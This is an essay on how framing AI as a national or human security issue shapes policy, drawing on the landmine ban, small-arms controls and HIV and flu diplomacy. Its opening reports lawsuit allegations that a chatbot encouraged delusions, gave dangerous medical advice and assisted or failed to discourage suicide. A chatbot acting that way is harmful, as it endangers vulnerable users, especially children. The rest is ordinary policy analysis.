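On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports allegations in the complaints that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", and the courts have not yet ruled.

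A national security official would barely notice these cases, though the same conversations might cause alarm if the chatbot's owner were Chinese. Sears's framing also excludes them. A supporter of human security would consider them an obvious priority, and King and Murray's measure gives great weight to a child's death because the child might lose 60 or 70 years of life.

But the measure would miss much of the other harm. King and Murray suggested a minimum health score of 0.25, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), and scored severe depression at 0.6. A teenager whom a chatbot had made severely depressed would therefore lose no years of human security unless the illness also shortened their life or reduced their schooling.

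Lawsuits like these are part of ordinary politics. Supporters of that approach would expect the threat of damages to make chatbots safer without any talk of emergencies. A human security advocate could reply that children in countries with weak courts may wait much longer for the same protection. Both predictions are plausible, and we could test the second by comparing the safeguards companies offer in different countries.

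### A government using AI against its own people

National security officials would readily count a rival's surveillance as a danger and could predict that it would help a hostile dictatorship survive. But they might assume, as Aschenbrenner does, that courts and laws would prevent abuse at home.

Human security advocates would rank this hazard at or near the top. They would expect a tool that officials bought to find terrorists to also be useful against protesters, and they would ask for limits before the purchase. They tend to overlook that strict limits could also make it harder to catch a foreign spy stealing a model.

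King and Murray's measure gives strange results here. If a government used AI to abolish free elections, everyone who had been above the minimum would drop below it, and the total would fall as far as if the government had killed them all. In a country that had never held a free election, everyone would already score zero, so the total would stay the same however many dissidents the government found and imprisoned. An analyst would have to count arrests and acts of censorship separately.

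Ordinary law is the best protection while judges can still rule against the government. It may fail once the government controls the courts, when outsiders can do little. Sears's framing might not help either, since a dictatorship can last for decades without causing civilisation to collapse.

### Five questions of fact

Ranking hazards does not tell a government which position to adopt. That also depends on whether each position's remedies work, and much of the disagreement about remedies comes down to five questions of fact:

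1. Can international rules work without the strongest states? If they can, countries outside the AI race could start writing limits now. If they can't, Washington and Beijing have to agree first.
2. Can rules work against a product that many people want? Defenders want a model that finds software flaws as much as attackers do, and millions of people who have never been harmed by a chatbot would object to losing one.
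3. Does security language make governments share or hoard? AISI published its December results, which gave hospitals and companies a chance to prepare. A government that saw the same results mainly as a military advantage might have kept them secret.
4. What has security language produced for AI so far? It may have brought money and useful safeguards, or mostly secrecy and sudden restrictions such as the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.
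5. Does changing the wording change support for a policy? If voters and officials would back the same safety test to protect the nation, children or humanity, advocates can spend less time choosing a framing and more time designing the test.

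## Landmines: can a ban work without the strongest states?

Supporters of human security who want rules for AI without waiting for the United States and China have a famous precedent in the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. A coalition of mostly small and middle powers created it, while the United States, Russia and China stayed out. No country left the treaty until December 2025, when Russia's neighbours began to withdraw because they wanted mines for their own defence.

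### A treaty written outside the UN talks

Governments first tried to control mines through the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its rules, revised in 1996, covered matters such as marking and removing mines but did not ban them. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), the talks produced so little because every state had to agree, including those that used mines most.

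The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), an alliance of private organisations, wanted a complete ban. While diplomats were discussing how armies should use mines, military officers were the natural experts. The campaigners talked instead about farmers, children and returning refugees who lost limbs years after a war had ended, and aid workers knew more about that than generals did. The political scientist Richard Price argued in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998) that campaigners succeeded partly by connecting mines to an older rule that armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians, which a mine can't do. Governments then had to defend in public a weapon they had long taken for granted.

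The campaign still had to answer officers who said they needed mines. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a study of 26 conflicts since the start of the Second World War, and military officers from 19 countries endorsed it. *Anti-personnel mines* (Droege and Brehm, 2025) summarises its conclusions. The study found no evidence that mines were indispensable. Soldiers with the right equipment could get through a minefield fairly quickly, and a minefield was effective only if defenders also covered it with gunfire. Armies rarely managed to mark and map their mines properly, and often injured their own troops.

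Mines can badly harm the army that lays them, as happened with an Australian minefield only 11 km long in southern Vietnam. *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* (Tollefsen and Evans, 2025) reports that mines of the type used there killed 55 Australian soldiers and wounded about 250 between 1967 and 1971. The minefield accounted for around a tenth of all Australian casualties in the war.

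The ICRC favoured a ban, so sceptics could question its choice of evidence, but the officers had no obvious reason to disparage a useful weapon. Their support gave ministers an answer to the claim that a ban would leave their armies defenceless.

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a conference in Ottawa for 50 states and 24 observers. At the end he set a deadline by inviting governments to return within fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. A state that opposed the ban could refuse to sign but could no longer prevent others from agreeing to it. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed. The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999, which Canada's Library of Parliament calls the fastest start for any multilateral arms treaty.

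President Clinton had championed a ban early on, but his government said it still needed mines in Korea. If negotiators had waited for the United States, the agreement would probably have contained an exception for Korea, and other governments might then have asked for their own.

### What the treaty bans

The treaty bans anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact, even if they are designed to deactivate themselves after a few weeks. A similar explosive is legal if a soldier has to trigger it by wire or radio. Finland's "ice mine", which its army used against the Soviet Union in the winter of 1939–40, remains lawful when triggered this way. Mines designed to stop vehicles are also outside the ban.

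Members promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". They have four years to destroy their stocks, apart from some mines for training, and ten years to clear their land. A member can withdraw six months after giving notice and explaining its reasons. But if it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains a member until the conflict is over.

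Members report on their own progress, and the ICBL checks on them through its annual *Landmine Monitor*. Some have broken the rules for years. Greece should have destroyed its stock by 2008 and Ukraine by 2010, but Landmine Monitor (2025) listed both as in violation because they still had mines.

### Has it worked?

The treaty's clearest result is the destruction of stockpiled mines. Global Rift, citing *Landmine Monitor 2026*, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total. Thirty-two members have also cleared all their known minefields. One of them, Croatia, finished in March 2026 after almost 30 years.

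Clearance under the treaty has been much slower than planned. In 2025, 26 of the 32 members with land still to clear had been working on it for at least 20 years. Members had hoped to finish everywhere by 2025, but a Monitor researcher quoted by UN News (2025) said that "2030 seems to be the new 2025." The Monitor's 2026 edition counts at least 65 countries and other areas where anti-personnel mines are known or suspected.

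Even so, membership seems to be associated with clearance. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) states that 95% of the mined land cleared in 2025 was in member states, though only 32 of the 57 contaminated countries and areas in the 2025 Monitor were members. The comparison is rough because Cambodia, Croatia and Iraq did most of the clearance, and governments that want to clear their land may also be the ones that join. But a demining agency in a member state can cite a legal deadline when it asks its finance ministry and foreign donors for money.

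Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024 and the most since 2020, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). At least 1,955 of them died (tu.no, *Mørkt år for minerydding*, 2026). About 84% of the casualties whose status was known were civilians, and half of the civilians whose age was known were children.

About half of the casualties occurred in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives 1,891 casualties for Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines, and 1,602 for Syria, where people are returning home after the fall of the Assad government. The figures also include casualties from unexploded shells and armed groups' homemade mines. But the treaty's supporters can't attribute all of the rise to these, because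 casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540.

Small states wrote the treaty's rules without the United States, which remains outside it, but they relied on American money to carry them out. The United States was the largest donor to mine clearance and related work, and demining programmes were badly exposed when it froze its funding in 2025. Victims have received little of the international funding (5% in 2025), although their injuries were the campaign's main argument.

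### Did the ban change countries that never joined?

The strongest case that the landmine ban worked without the most powerful states is *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), by the political scientist Adam Bower. It argues that a treaty can change what governments regard as acceptable even when those states refuse to join, and that the United States moved towards the ban without accepting it as law.

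The American record up to 2024 supports him. According to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), the United States made no new anti-personnel mines and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. It transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. President Obama decided to follow the treaty's terms everywhere except the Korean peninsula, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Land mines are back*.

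It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from the treaty. The United States had stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty opened for signature, and American forces had other weapons that could do the same job. Tollefsen and Evans, who work on weapons at the ICRC, say that guided weapons, drones and better sensors can now block an enemy's movement, and that the design of anti-personnel mines has barely changed since the 1980s. They present this as a reason to keep the ban, but it also suggests that many armies would have bought fewer mines even without a ban.

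The countries that joined did not always give up much, either. Sean Watts, a law professor at the US Military Academy, points out in *Assessing the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Mine Convention Withdrawals* (Lieber Institute, 2025) that many faced no serious threat of invasion or had allies who could still lay mines. The Marshall Islands, which ratified the treaty in 2025, has no land borders and no regular army.

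Two pieces of evidence suggest that the treaty had an effect of its own:

- Finland joined in 2012 although it has a 1,300 km border with Russia. When its government later proposed leaving, it said mines would have largely the same military significance as before Finland joined. If that is right, Finland had given up a weapon it still considered useful.
- American policy changed with the president more than with the army's needs. Donald Trump's first administration relaxed the limits in 2020, Joe Biden restored most of them in 2022, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed them again in December 2025. Generals' demand for mines is unlikely to have risen and fallen on that schedule, so some presidents were probably responding to international opinion.

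The same American reversals show how easily a state outside the treaty can change its policy. Other states outside it had changed less to begin with. In 2025 the Monitor listed 12 countries that made anti-personnel mines or reserved the right to, and it believed that India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea were producing or developing them. Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine since 2022. The ban probably sped up the disposal of a weapon that many armies were losing interest in, and persuaded a few to give up more than they otherwise would have. There is little evidence that it restrained any government outside the treaty that wanted mines while fighting a major war.

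### Why five countries left

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawing from the treaty, and Finland soon followed. The three Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland early in 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines, says Poland plans to buy nearly 15 million mines and Finland to make one million from 2028. Together these would equal more than a quarter of the mines that the treaty's members have destroyed.

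The leavers' military argument is that mines give defenders time. Watts explains that Russian infantry in Ukraine try to find and overrun thinly held positions. A minefield slows the attackers or pushes them into range of the defenders' guns, so a smaller army can hold a longer front. In a brief for ICDS, a security research institute in Estonia, Théa Delval and Luca Rogers cite the defences that Russia built in occupied Ukraine before the summer of 2023, which stretched for more than 800 km. Their dense minefields helped stop Ukraine's counteroffensive. The Baltic governments now plan fortifications up to 50 km deep along their borders. They say they would lay anti-personnel mines there only if fighting began, and hope that announcing this will deter an attack.

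The treaty's withdrawal clause also gave Ukraine's neighbours a legal reason to leave quickly. Members cannot withdraw while they are at war, so Ukraine could not leave, and its neighbours did not want to end up in the same position. The clause was supposed to stop members from abandoning the ban when they were most tempted to use mines, but it seems to have encouraged frightened members to leave while they were still at peace.

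In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was "suspending" the treaty for the duration of the war. It argued that nobody could have foreseen such circumstances when it joined. Delval and Rogers sympathize with Ukraine but find this legal argument difficult to sustain, since the treaty's whole purpose is to restrain the use of mines in war. The other members rejected the suspension at their meeting in Geneva that December. *Landmine Monitor 2026* lists Ukraine among the countries that have used anti-personnel mines.

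Watts thinks critics are wrong to call the withdrawals an attack on the law of war. The treaty allowed governments to leave, and they did so openly when the conditions under which they had joined changed. That is a fair defence of the governments' honesty, but whether leaving made their people safer depends on how useful the mines would be.

### The humanitarian reply

*Why states should remain in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (Toombs, 2026) argues that states leaving the treaty could lawfully defend their borders by combining explosives that a soldier sets off with drones, ground sensors, physical barriers and fast-moving troops. Such defences let a commander stop an attack without blowing up civilians or retreating comrades. Toombs, who works for the charity Humanity & Inclusion, adds that both armies in Ukraine have broken through complex minefields when they had enough equipment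 and training.

Delval and Rogers acknowledge that their account of the fighting covers landmines in general. The minefields that slowed Ukraine's tanks in 2023 contained anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows. Tollefsen and Evans report that Russian and Norwegian analyses of the war's first 1,000 days contain no significant evidence that anti-personnel mines gave either side a measurable advantage. But they add that such reports rarely separate the two kinds of mine, so the lack of evidence does not show that anti-personnel mines made no difference. Armies have traditionally used anti-personnel mines to stop enemy engineers from clearing anti-vehicle mines on foot, and nobody has measured how much that protection helped in Ukraine.

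Military officers in the countries that withdrew provide better support for the humanitarian side. In a 2026 article for the ICRC, the heads of four Nordic Red Cross societies recall that military leaders in Estonia and Latvia said shortly before the withdrawals that anti-personnel mines were not militarily necessary. Politicians may have had a different purpose, such as showing Russia that their countries would fight. If so, the mines' value comes mostly from the announcement, and a few more mines would be unlikely to deter an army that has accepted enormous losses in Ukraine.

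The long-term harm would fall mainly on the people the mines are meant to defend. An Estonian farmer near the border has good reason to fear a Russian invasion, but if Estonia mined the fields and won, the farmer would still have to live beside the mines. Self-destructing mines would reduce this danger, but some fail, so deminers still have to treat the whole area as dangerous. Human security requires a government to count both the lives it hopes to save during the war and the injuries to its own farmers afterwards, which does not automatically favour the ban.

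Critics also fear that the withdrawals will spread. Some members of parliament in Denmark, Norway and Sweden have called for their countries to leave too. So far, though, the ban has held in most of the world. It has failed where governments most feared an invasion, and every country that has left borders Russia. The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon have joined since the start of 2025, Lebanon during an armed conflict, and the treaty now has 162 members.

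### Which of these conditions does advanced AI share?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have already tried to repeat the Ottawa process. An attempt to do the same for advanced AI would start with only some of the conditions that made the mine ban possible.

| Condition | Anti-personnel mines | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Yes: survivors could show what a mine had done to them | Partly: families are suing over chatbots, but nobody can yet point to the victims of a superintelligence |
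| Low military value | Mostly, in the view of many officers | No: governments expect AI to make their armies much stronger |
| A clear object to ban | Yes: a device that a person sets off by stepping on it or coming near | Not for AI in general, though governments could define narrower acts, such as a very large training run |
| Easy verification | Partly: investigators can dig up a mine but may not know who laid it | Partly: satellites can see a large data centre but not what its owners are training |

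The most serious gap in the comparison with AI is that landmines have low military value. Five countries left the mine ban for a weapon that some of their own commanders did not want. A government that thought superintelligence would decide the next war, as Aschenbrenner does, would have a far stronger reason to leave an AI treaty or never join. Small arms are a closer comparison because almost every army and police force wants them.

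Defining what an AI ban covers would also be difficult. A soldier can tell whether a person or a trigger wire sets off a mine, but the same AI model can find software flaws for a hospital's defenders or for its attackers. A limit on the computing power that developers use in training would be easier to write, but it would need frequent revision as training methods improved.

The mine ban has never had perfect verification. In 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines along their border. Cambodia denied it, and both countries remained in the treaty. The treaty could survive such disputes because a few hidden mines would not let one country dominate another. Aschenbrenner fears that a secret superintelligence project would, so an AI treaty would need much better inspections.

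The mine ban could also protect people in the countries that carried it out, whatever Russia or the United States did. Croatia, for example, made its people safer by clearing its minefields. Some AI rules work the same way. A country can restrict its police's use of facial recognition or require companies to make chatbots safer for children, and its people will benefit even if no other government does the same. Small and middle powers could agree on such rules now, and large companies might follow them elsewhere to avoid making several versions of a product.

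A treaty to prevent loss of control would not protect its members in this way. If 162 countries promised not to build a superintelligence and one American or Chinese lab built one anyway, people in all 162 would still be in danger. Those countries could still pressure the United States and China, and could prepare a text for them to sign. Withdrawal would matter here too. Six months' notice gives neighbours time to prepare for new minefields, but six months may be longer than one superpower's whole lead over the other in AI.

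## Small arms: can limits work on a weapon in wide demand?

Small arms are weapons that one person can carry and fire, such as pistols and rifles. Krause recalls that Switzerland, Canada and Norway took them up as the obvious next cause after the mine ban. Many of the same campaigners joined the three governments and again talked about civilians rather than military balance. Governments have since agreed on a voluntary programme against illegal trafficking and a treaty on arms exports, but neither bans any weapon.

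### A much bigger killer than mines

Small arms killed more than 260,000 people in 2021, 45% of all violent deaths, the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council (Global Issues, *Over 700 a day dying from small arms fire*, 2023). That is more than a hundred times the known deaths from mines and other leftover explosives in 2025. Governments have not chosen which weapons to ban by death toll, or they would have started with guns.

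Most guns belong to private citizens. *Global Firearms Holdings*, by the Geneva research centre Small Arms Survey, estimates that the world had just over one billion firearms in 2017. Civilians owned 857 million of them, up from 650 million in 2006, while armies had 133 million and police forces 23 million. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, citing the same research, reported that 393 million of the civilian guns were in the United States.

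Much of the killing with small arms happens outside war zones. Six countries (the United States, Brazil, Colombia, India, Mexico and Venezuela) accounted for nearly 60% of firearm deaths in 2023, according to Think Global Health's *A Roadmap to Effective Gun Violence Policy* (2026). Governments generally treat such deaths as a matter for domestic policing and criminal law rather than diplomacy. But guns from one country can kill people in another, who have no say in the first country's gun laws. Small Arms Survey's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says firearms account for up to 86% of homicides in parts of the Caribbean, where traffickers bring them in mostly by sea, particularly from the United States.

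### The 2001 Programme of Action

In July 2001 UN members met in New York and adopted a Programme of Action against the illicit trade in small arms. Governments promised to:

- make it a crime to produce or trade guns without permission;
- require manufacturers to mark each weapon, and keep records so that police can trace it;
- license exports and regulate the brokers who arrange them;
- guard the stockpiles of their armies and police, and destroy what they no longer need.

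SEESAC (2026), a UN-backed arms control centre for south-eastern Europe, calls the Programme "politically binding". A government that ignores it may be embarrassed but breaks no law. The delegates worked by consensus, and a voluntary text was the most they would all accept.

The American delegation also had two measures removed. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, refused to accept limits on civilian ownership, citing the constitutional right to bear arms. He opposed a ban on supplying groups other than governments, arguing that rebels might need weapons against a genocidal regime. African governments had badly wanted that ban because foreign suppliers had armed rebels in many of their wars, but they gave way to save the agreement. The Colombian diplomat who chaired the conference publicly blamed the omissions on the concerns of one state.

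Bolton's second argument was about protecting people from their own government, which is also a central concern of human security. Many gun owners reason similarly when they say they need a weapon because the police can't or won't protect them. The campaigners could answer that guns kill far more people than they save, but they could no longer claim to be the only side speaking for ordinary people, as they could in the landmine campaign, when hardly anyone argued that civilians needed the weapon.

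### The Arms Trade Treaty

Campaigners had more success with exports. The Arms Trade Treaty covers small arms along with tanks, warplanes and other conventional weapons. Its preamble accepts that people may lawfully own some of these weapons for sport and recreation. Suppose a foreign army accused of massacres wants to buy rifles. An official in the exporting country would have to work through these steps:

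1. Refuse if the sale would break a UN arms embargo or another treaty.
2. Refuse if the government knows that the buyer would use the rifles for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or certain other war crimes.
3. Otherwise, assess the risk that the rifles would undermine peace or help someone commit serious violations of human rights law or the law of war.
4. Consider ways to reduce the risk, such as assurances from the buyer, and refuse if an "overriding risk" remains.

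The treaty doesn't define "overriding", and no outside body can reverse the exporter's decision, so an official who wants a sale to go ahead has wide discretion to approve it.

The United States agreed in 2009 to support negotiations, provided they ran by consensus. A 2012 conference ended without a text after the Americans asked for more time, and in March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final draft. Its supporters took the draft to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority. On 2 April 2013, 154 states voted for it, only those three voted against it, and 23 abstained, including Russia, China and India.

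Canada had similarly bypassed the consensus talks on mines, but it did so before anyone had written the treaty. The arms trade negotiators had already spent years adjusting their draft to suit sceptics, and they kept the text with all its concessions when they gave up on consensus.

By August 2026 the treaty had 118 members. Solmirano (2026), in *Status of Participation*, counts 33 of the 50 largest exporters among them, but these 33 account for less than half of the top 50's trade, mainly because the United States is not a member. It supplied 42% of the world's exports of major arms in 2021–25, according to SIPRI (2026), whose figures leave out most small arms. President Obama's government signed the treaty, although 53 senators had already voted against joining, and President Trump renounced the signature in 2019 in a speech to the National Rifle Association. Russia never signed. It was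 still the third-largest exporter in 2021–25, with a 6.8% share, as Ukrainska Pravda reported in *Russia ranked third biggest arms exporter in 2021-2025 despite sharp fall* (2026). China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020.

Supporters of the treaty have tried to recruit the remaining governments with workshops and legal help, because they think many know too little about it. Small Arms Survey found that many of the governments that never signed chose not to after considering whether the treaty suited their security priorities and did what it promised, so more publicity is unlikely to change their minds.

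### Has the treaty changed who buys weapons?

Total arms exports are a poor test of the treaty, because its drafters never promised a smaller arms trade. Between 2016–20 and 2021–25, exports rose by 27% for the United States, which is outside the treaty, but also by 21% for France and 15% for Germany, which are members. Russia's fell by 64%, but it was using up its weapons in a war. A fairer test would be whether members sell less to abusive governments than similar non-members do.

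The evidence on that is mixed. The political scientist Jennifer Erickson, in *Dangerous Trade* (2015), concluded that large democratic exporters backed humanitarian export rules mainly to protect their reputations abroad, and that scandals at home helped improve their compliance. The leader of the ATT Monitor, a project that checks how members carry out the treaty, described a similar pattern at the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026), saying that some members had stopped or limited sales to countries at war, though the treaty was not always their main reason.

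The war in Gaza shows that membership of the Arms Trade Treaty can have little effect on whether a country supplies weapons. Germany, a member, supplied 31% of the major arms that Israel imported in 2021–25, SIPRI reports, second only to the United States with 68%, though some deliveries came before the war. In May 2024 the American government, which had no treaty obligation to do so, paused a shipment of about 3,500 heavy bombs because it feared for civilians in Rafah. It later released the bombs. The treaty had more effect in the Netherlands, where an appeal court relied partly on it in February 2024 when ordering the government to stop sending parts for F-35 fighters to Israel. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that the government should decide, but told it to reassess the export licence.

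Courts and journalists can only challenge sales they know about. Members must report their exports and imports each year, but ATT Monitor's *The 2026 Report* (2026) found that both the reporting rate for 2024 and the share of members submitting meaningfully transparent reports were the lowest yet. According to Nijs's *Status of Reporting* (2026), 61% of the 115 members that owed a report for 2025 had submitted one by late August 2026. If Erickson is right about scandals, this secrecy weakens one of the few pressures that work.

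### The Programme in June 2026

About 140 states met in New York in June 2026 to review the Programme of Action. Pax Christi International's *Report on the Ninth Biennial Meeting of States* (2026) describes a week that was mostly hopeful until the United States and Iran raised objections at the end. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, the United States asked for separate votes on three paragraphs, about help for poorer states, hiring on grounds other than merit, and technology transfer. Iran objected to passages on trafficking by sea. Delegates rejected separate votes by 94 to 3 and then adopted the whole text by 128 to 1.

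The lopsided vote is weaker evidence of support for gun control than it seems. A late amendment made the measures "subject to the respective constitutional and legal systems of states", though without affecting their duties under international law. Governments could therefore vote for the text without expecting to change their laws.

The talks are also moving more slowly than changes in how guns are made and trafficked, as the chair of a new group of experts acknowledged. The group discussed 3D-printed guns and guns with interchangeable parts, which can leave one weapon with several serial numbers. Some governments have made it a crime to share or download the design files for 3D-printed guns. The group must agree on its recommendations by consensus, and its next meeting is in 2028.

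### Why the campaign won less

The most obvious explanation is that guns have lawful uses. Police officers carry them, farmers shoot pests and hunters shoot deer. A person aiming a rifle, unlike a mine, can tell a soldier from a child, so the campaigners had to blame the user or the seller.

This also left them with no specific type of weapon to ban. A police officer's pistol becomes illicit when a thief takes it, though the pistol itself hasn't changed. Enforcing rules against the illicit trade therefore requires tracking each weapon from owner to owner for decades, and criminals can defeat the tracking at any point by grinding off the serial number.

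Gun makers have more to lose than landmine makers did, because guns sell in far greater numbers and to private buyers as well as armies. Companies in the Philippines worried about the cost of complying with the Arms Trade Treaty and about its risk assessments, according to the ATT Working Group on Treaty Universalization's *Co-Chairs’ Report to CSP12* (2026). The Philippines still joined, as did France, Germany and China, which all have large arms industries. Profits seem more likely to make governments insist on loose rules than reject rules altogether.

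The political scientist Clifford Bob emphasises organised opposition. In *The Global Right Wing and the Clash of World Politics* (2012), he criticises scholars of international campaigns for mostly studying progressive activists and overlooking the rivals who fight them in the same institutions. Unlike the campaign against landmines, efforts to limit small arms faced a mass movement of weapon owners. Gun groups set up their own international federation in 1997 and obtained access to UN meetings. The NRA also advised opponents of a proposed ban on gun sales in Brazil, which 64% of voters rejected in a 2005 referendum.

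The opposition is still active. NRA-ILA's *UN Officials Declare “We Have Lawyers”* (2026), an article by the NRA's lobbying arm that Shooting News Weekly reprinted, warns that a proposed code of conduct for the gun industry could make shippers, insurers and banks liable for crimes committed with the weapons. Its complaint that UN experts left gun makers out of technical discussions may be reasonable, since manufacturers know how serial numbers work. But it accuses the chair of preventing a vote in June without mentioning either of the two votes delegates held.

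Bob's account works best for the United States, where treaties need a two-thirds majority in the Senate and gun owners vote. It explains much less about the other countries that have not joined the Arms Trade Treaty. India, for example, buys a lot of weapons and feared that exporters could use the treaty to cut off its supplies.

The campaigners disagreed among themselves too. Some wanted stricter gun laws at home, others cared mostly about exports to war zones, and some peace groups feared that a treaty would make the arms trade look respectable. Krause, who directed the Small Arms Survey's programme, describes how the work spread from tracing and export codes to disarming former fighters, reforming the police and reducing people's demand for guns. He had good reason to welcome this, since most weapons in violent places come from local sources and people are reluctant to give them up until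 they trust the state to protect them. But a campaign to reform the police everywhere is much harder to turn into a treaty than a campaign against one device.

Of these explanations, lawful demand probably matters most, because the others largely follow from it. People who want guns keep the manufacturers in business and join the NRA, and their reasons for wanting guns divided the campaign. A better-organised coalition might have won stricter reporting or kept the ban on arming rebels, but it seems unlikely to have won anything like the mine ban.

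### Is advanced AI more like a gun than a mine?

Advanced AI, like small arms, is in wide demand. It is a general-purpose product with hundreds of millions of lawful users, sold by rich companies. A humanitarian campaign against AI in general would probably produce only voluntary promises. Conditions on particular sales look more achievable. Before approving an export of advanced chips, or foreign access to a model that is dangerously good at hacking, an official could assess what the buyer is likely to do with it, as the Arms Trade Treaty requires for rifles. The treaty's record suggests that someone other than the seller's own government should be able to check that assessment.

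The supply of advanced AI is easier to limit than the supply of small arms. SIPRI counts 66 states that exported major arms in 2021–25, and anyone with a 3D printer can now try to make a pistol. Only a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, can train the most capable models, and most of the advanced chips come from Taiwan. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also cut off a customer, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026, whereas a gun maker can't disable a rifle it has already sold. Developers lose this control once they publish a model's weights, which people can then copy as easily as the design file for a printed gun.

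A rule is easier to enforce when there are few suppliers, but each supplier's consent then matters more. Five countries account for 70% of major arms exports, and the largest of them is not a party to the Arms Trade Treaty.

The comparison with small arms is weakest for loss of control. A rifle does nothing until somebody fires it, so an official can learn most of what matters by studying the buyer. With an AI system, the official would also have to study the product, and might have to refuse even a buyer with an excellent record.

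## Pandemics: do security arguments make states share or hoard?

In a pandemic, the usual complaint is that governments let too little cross their borders, unlike with small arms, where campaigners complain that they let too many weapons through. A country may hold back virus samples that foreign scientists need for a vaccine, and the countries that make the vaccine may keep it for themselves. Diplomats have described epidemics as threats both to states and to people, so the record gives some idea of how security arguments affect sharing.

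People often confuse the claim that security language brings in money and attention with the claim that it steers them towards the concerns of the states that use it. The added money and attention could help people with a disease, while the poorest of them lose out because those states' concerns determine where it goes.

### HIV/AIDS at the Security Council

Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador to the UN, helped to bring AIDS before the Security Council in January 2000. He thought it a cruel irony that peacekeepers might spread HIV among the people they had come to protect. In *Resolution 1308* (2000), adopted that July, the Council warned that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". Its requests were much narrower, and most concerned peacekeepers, who were to get training in prevention, voluntary testing and treatment. The Council expressed "keen interest"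 in further discussion of treatment for everyone else.

The political scientist Stefan Elbe weighed the gains and costs of such language in *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006). He accepted that it could raise awareness and money, but saw four dangers:

- Armies and intelligence agencies, which can override the civil liberties of people with HIV, might displace civil society groups.
- Donors might help only where their own national interest was at stake.
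- Governments might treat their soldiers and elites first, because these keep the state secure.
- Calling the illness an overwhelming threat might undo years of work to reduce the fear of people who have it.

Elbe did not conclude that everyone should drop security language. In another article, Elbe wanted people to recognise the security side of AIDS so that the response to the pandemic would match its scale.

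*The National Security Implications of HIV/AIDS* (Feldbaum, Lee and Patel, 2006) concludes that security arguments won more political commitment and funding. The largest new programme was PEPFAR, the American AIDS plan, for which President George W. Bush proposed $15 billion over five years in 2003. But Bush called it "a work of mercy" and pointed out that the cost of a year's treatment had fallen from $12,000 to less than $300. Evangelical Christians and AIDS activists had also lobbied for help. Security arguments probably contributed to the funding, but it is hard to say how much.

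There is less evidence that the money went to countries the US feared. Twelve of PEPFAR's first 15 focus countries were in sub-Saharan Africa, where the epidemic was worst. Gupta, Tsai and colleagues (2018), in *Have geopolitics influenced decisions on American health foreign assistance efforts*, compared planned US health aid to 80 countries between 2009 and 2016 with an annual survey of threats to American interests. Median aid was $1.16 per person in countries that posed no threat and $0.20 in those that posed a critical one. The gap remained after they adjusted for national income and other aid. But they did not adjust for HIV rates, and several southern African countries have severe epidemics and little bearing on American security. The result is evidence against the idea that donors simply fund the countries they fear, but it doesn't show whether fear affects which diseases they fund.

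Elbe's worry about soldiers had some basis. Feldbaum and colleagues report that some governments classified HIV rates in their armed forces as national security secrets, which made prevention harder for the troops and for civilians around them. Here, treating a disease as a security matter led governments to hoard information.

The security case also relied on some alarming forecasts. One analyst calculated that serious epidemics in Russia, India and China could produce between 193 and 259 million new HIV cases by 2025. UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, now estimates that roughly 90 million people worldwide have caught the virus since the epidemic began. The warning may have helped to prevent such epidemics, but forecasts of security threats deserve as much checking as other forecasts.

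### Indonesia's claim on a vaccine

In the mid-2000s, H5N1 bird flu was killing more people in Indonesia than anywhere else. Countries sent flu samples free of charge to a network of laboratories coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO), and the laboratories passed viruses on to vaccine makers. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, which Indonesians might be unable to afford. From early 2007, Indonesia refused to share samples without a claim on the vaccines made from them.

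Lawyers call such a bargain access and benefit sharing. A country gives access to genetic resources and data only on terms both sides agreed beforehand, and receives a fair share of the benefits (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). Indonesia appealed to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that recognises states' rights over their biological resources. Indonesia's critics pointed to WHO's revised International Health Regulations, but these did not become binding until 15 June 2007, according to *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*.

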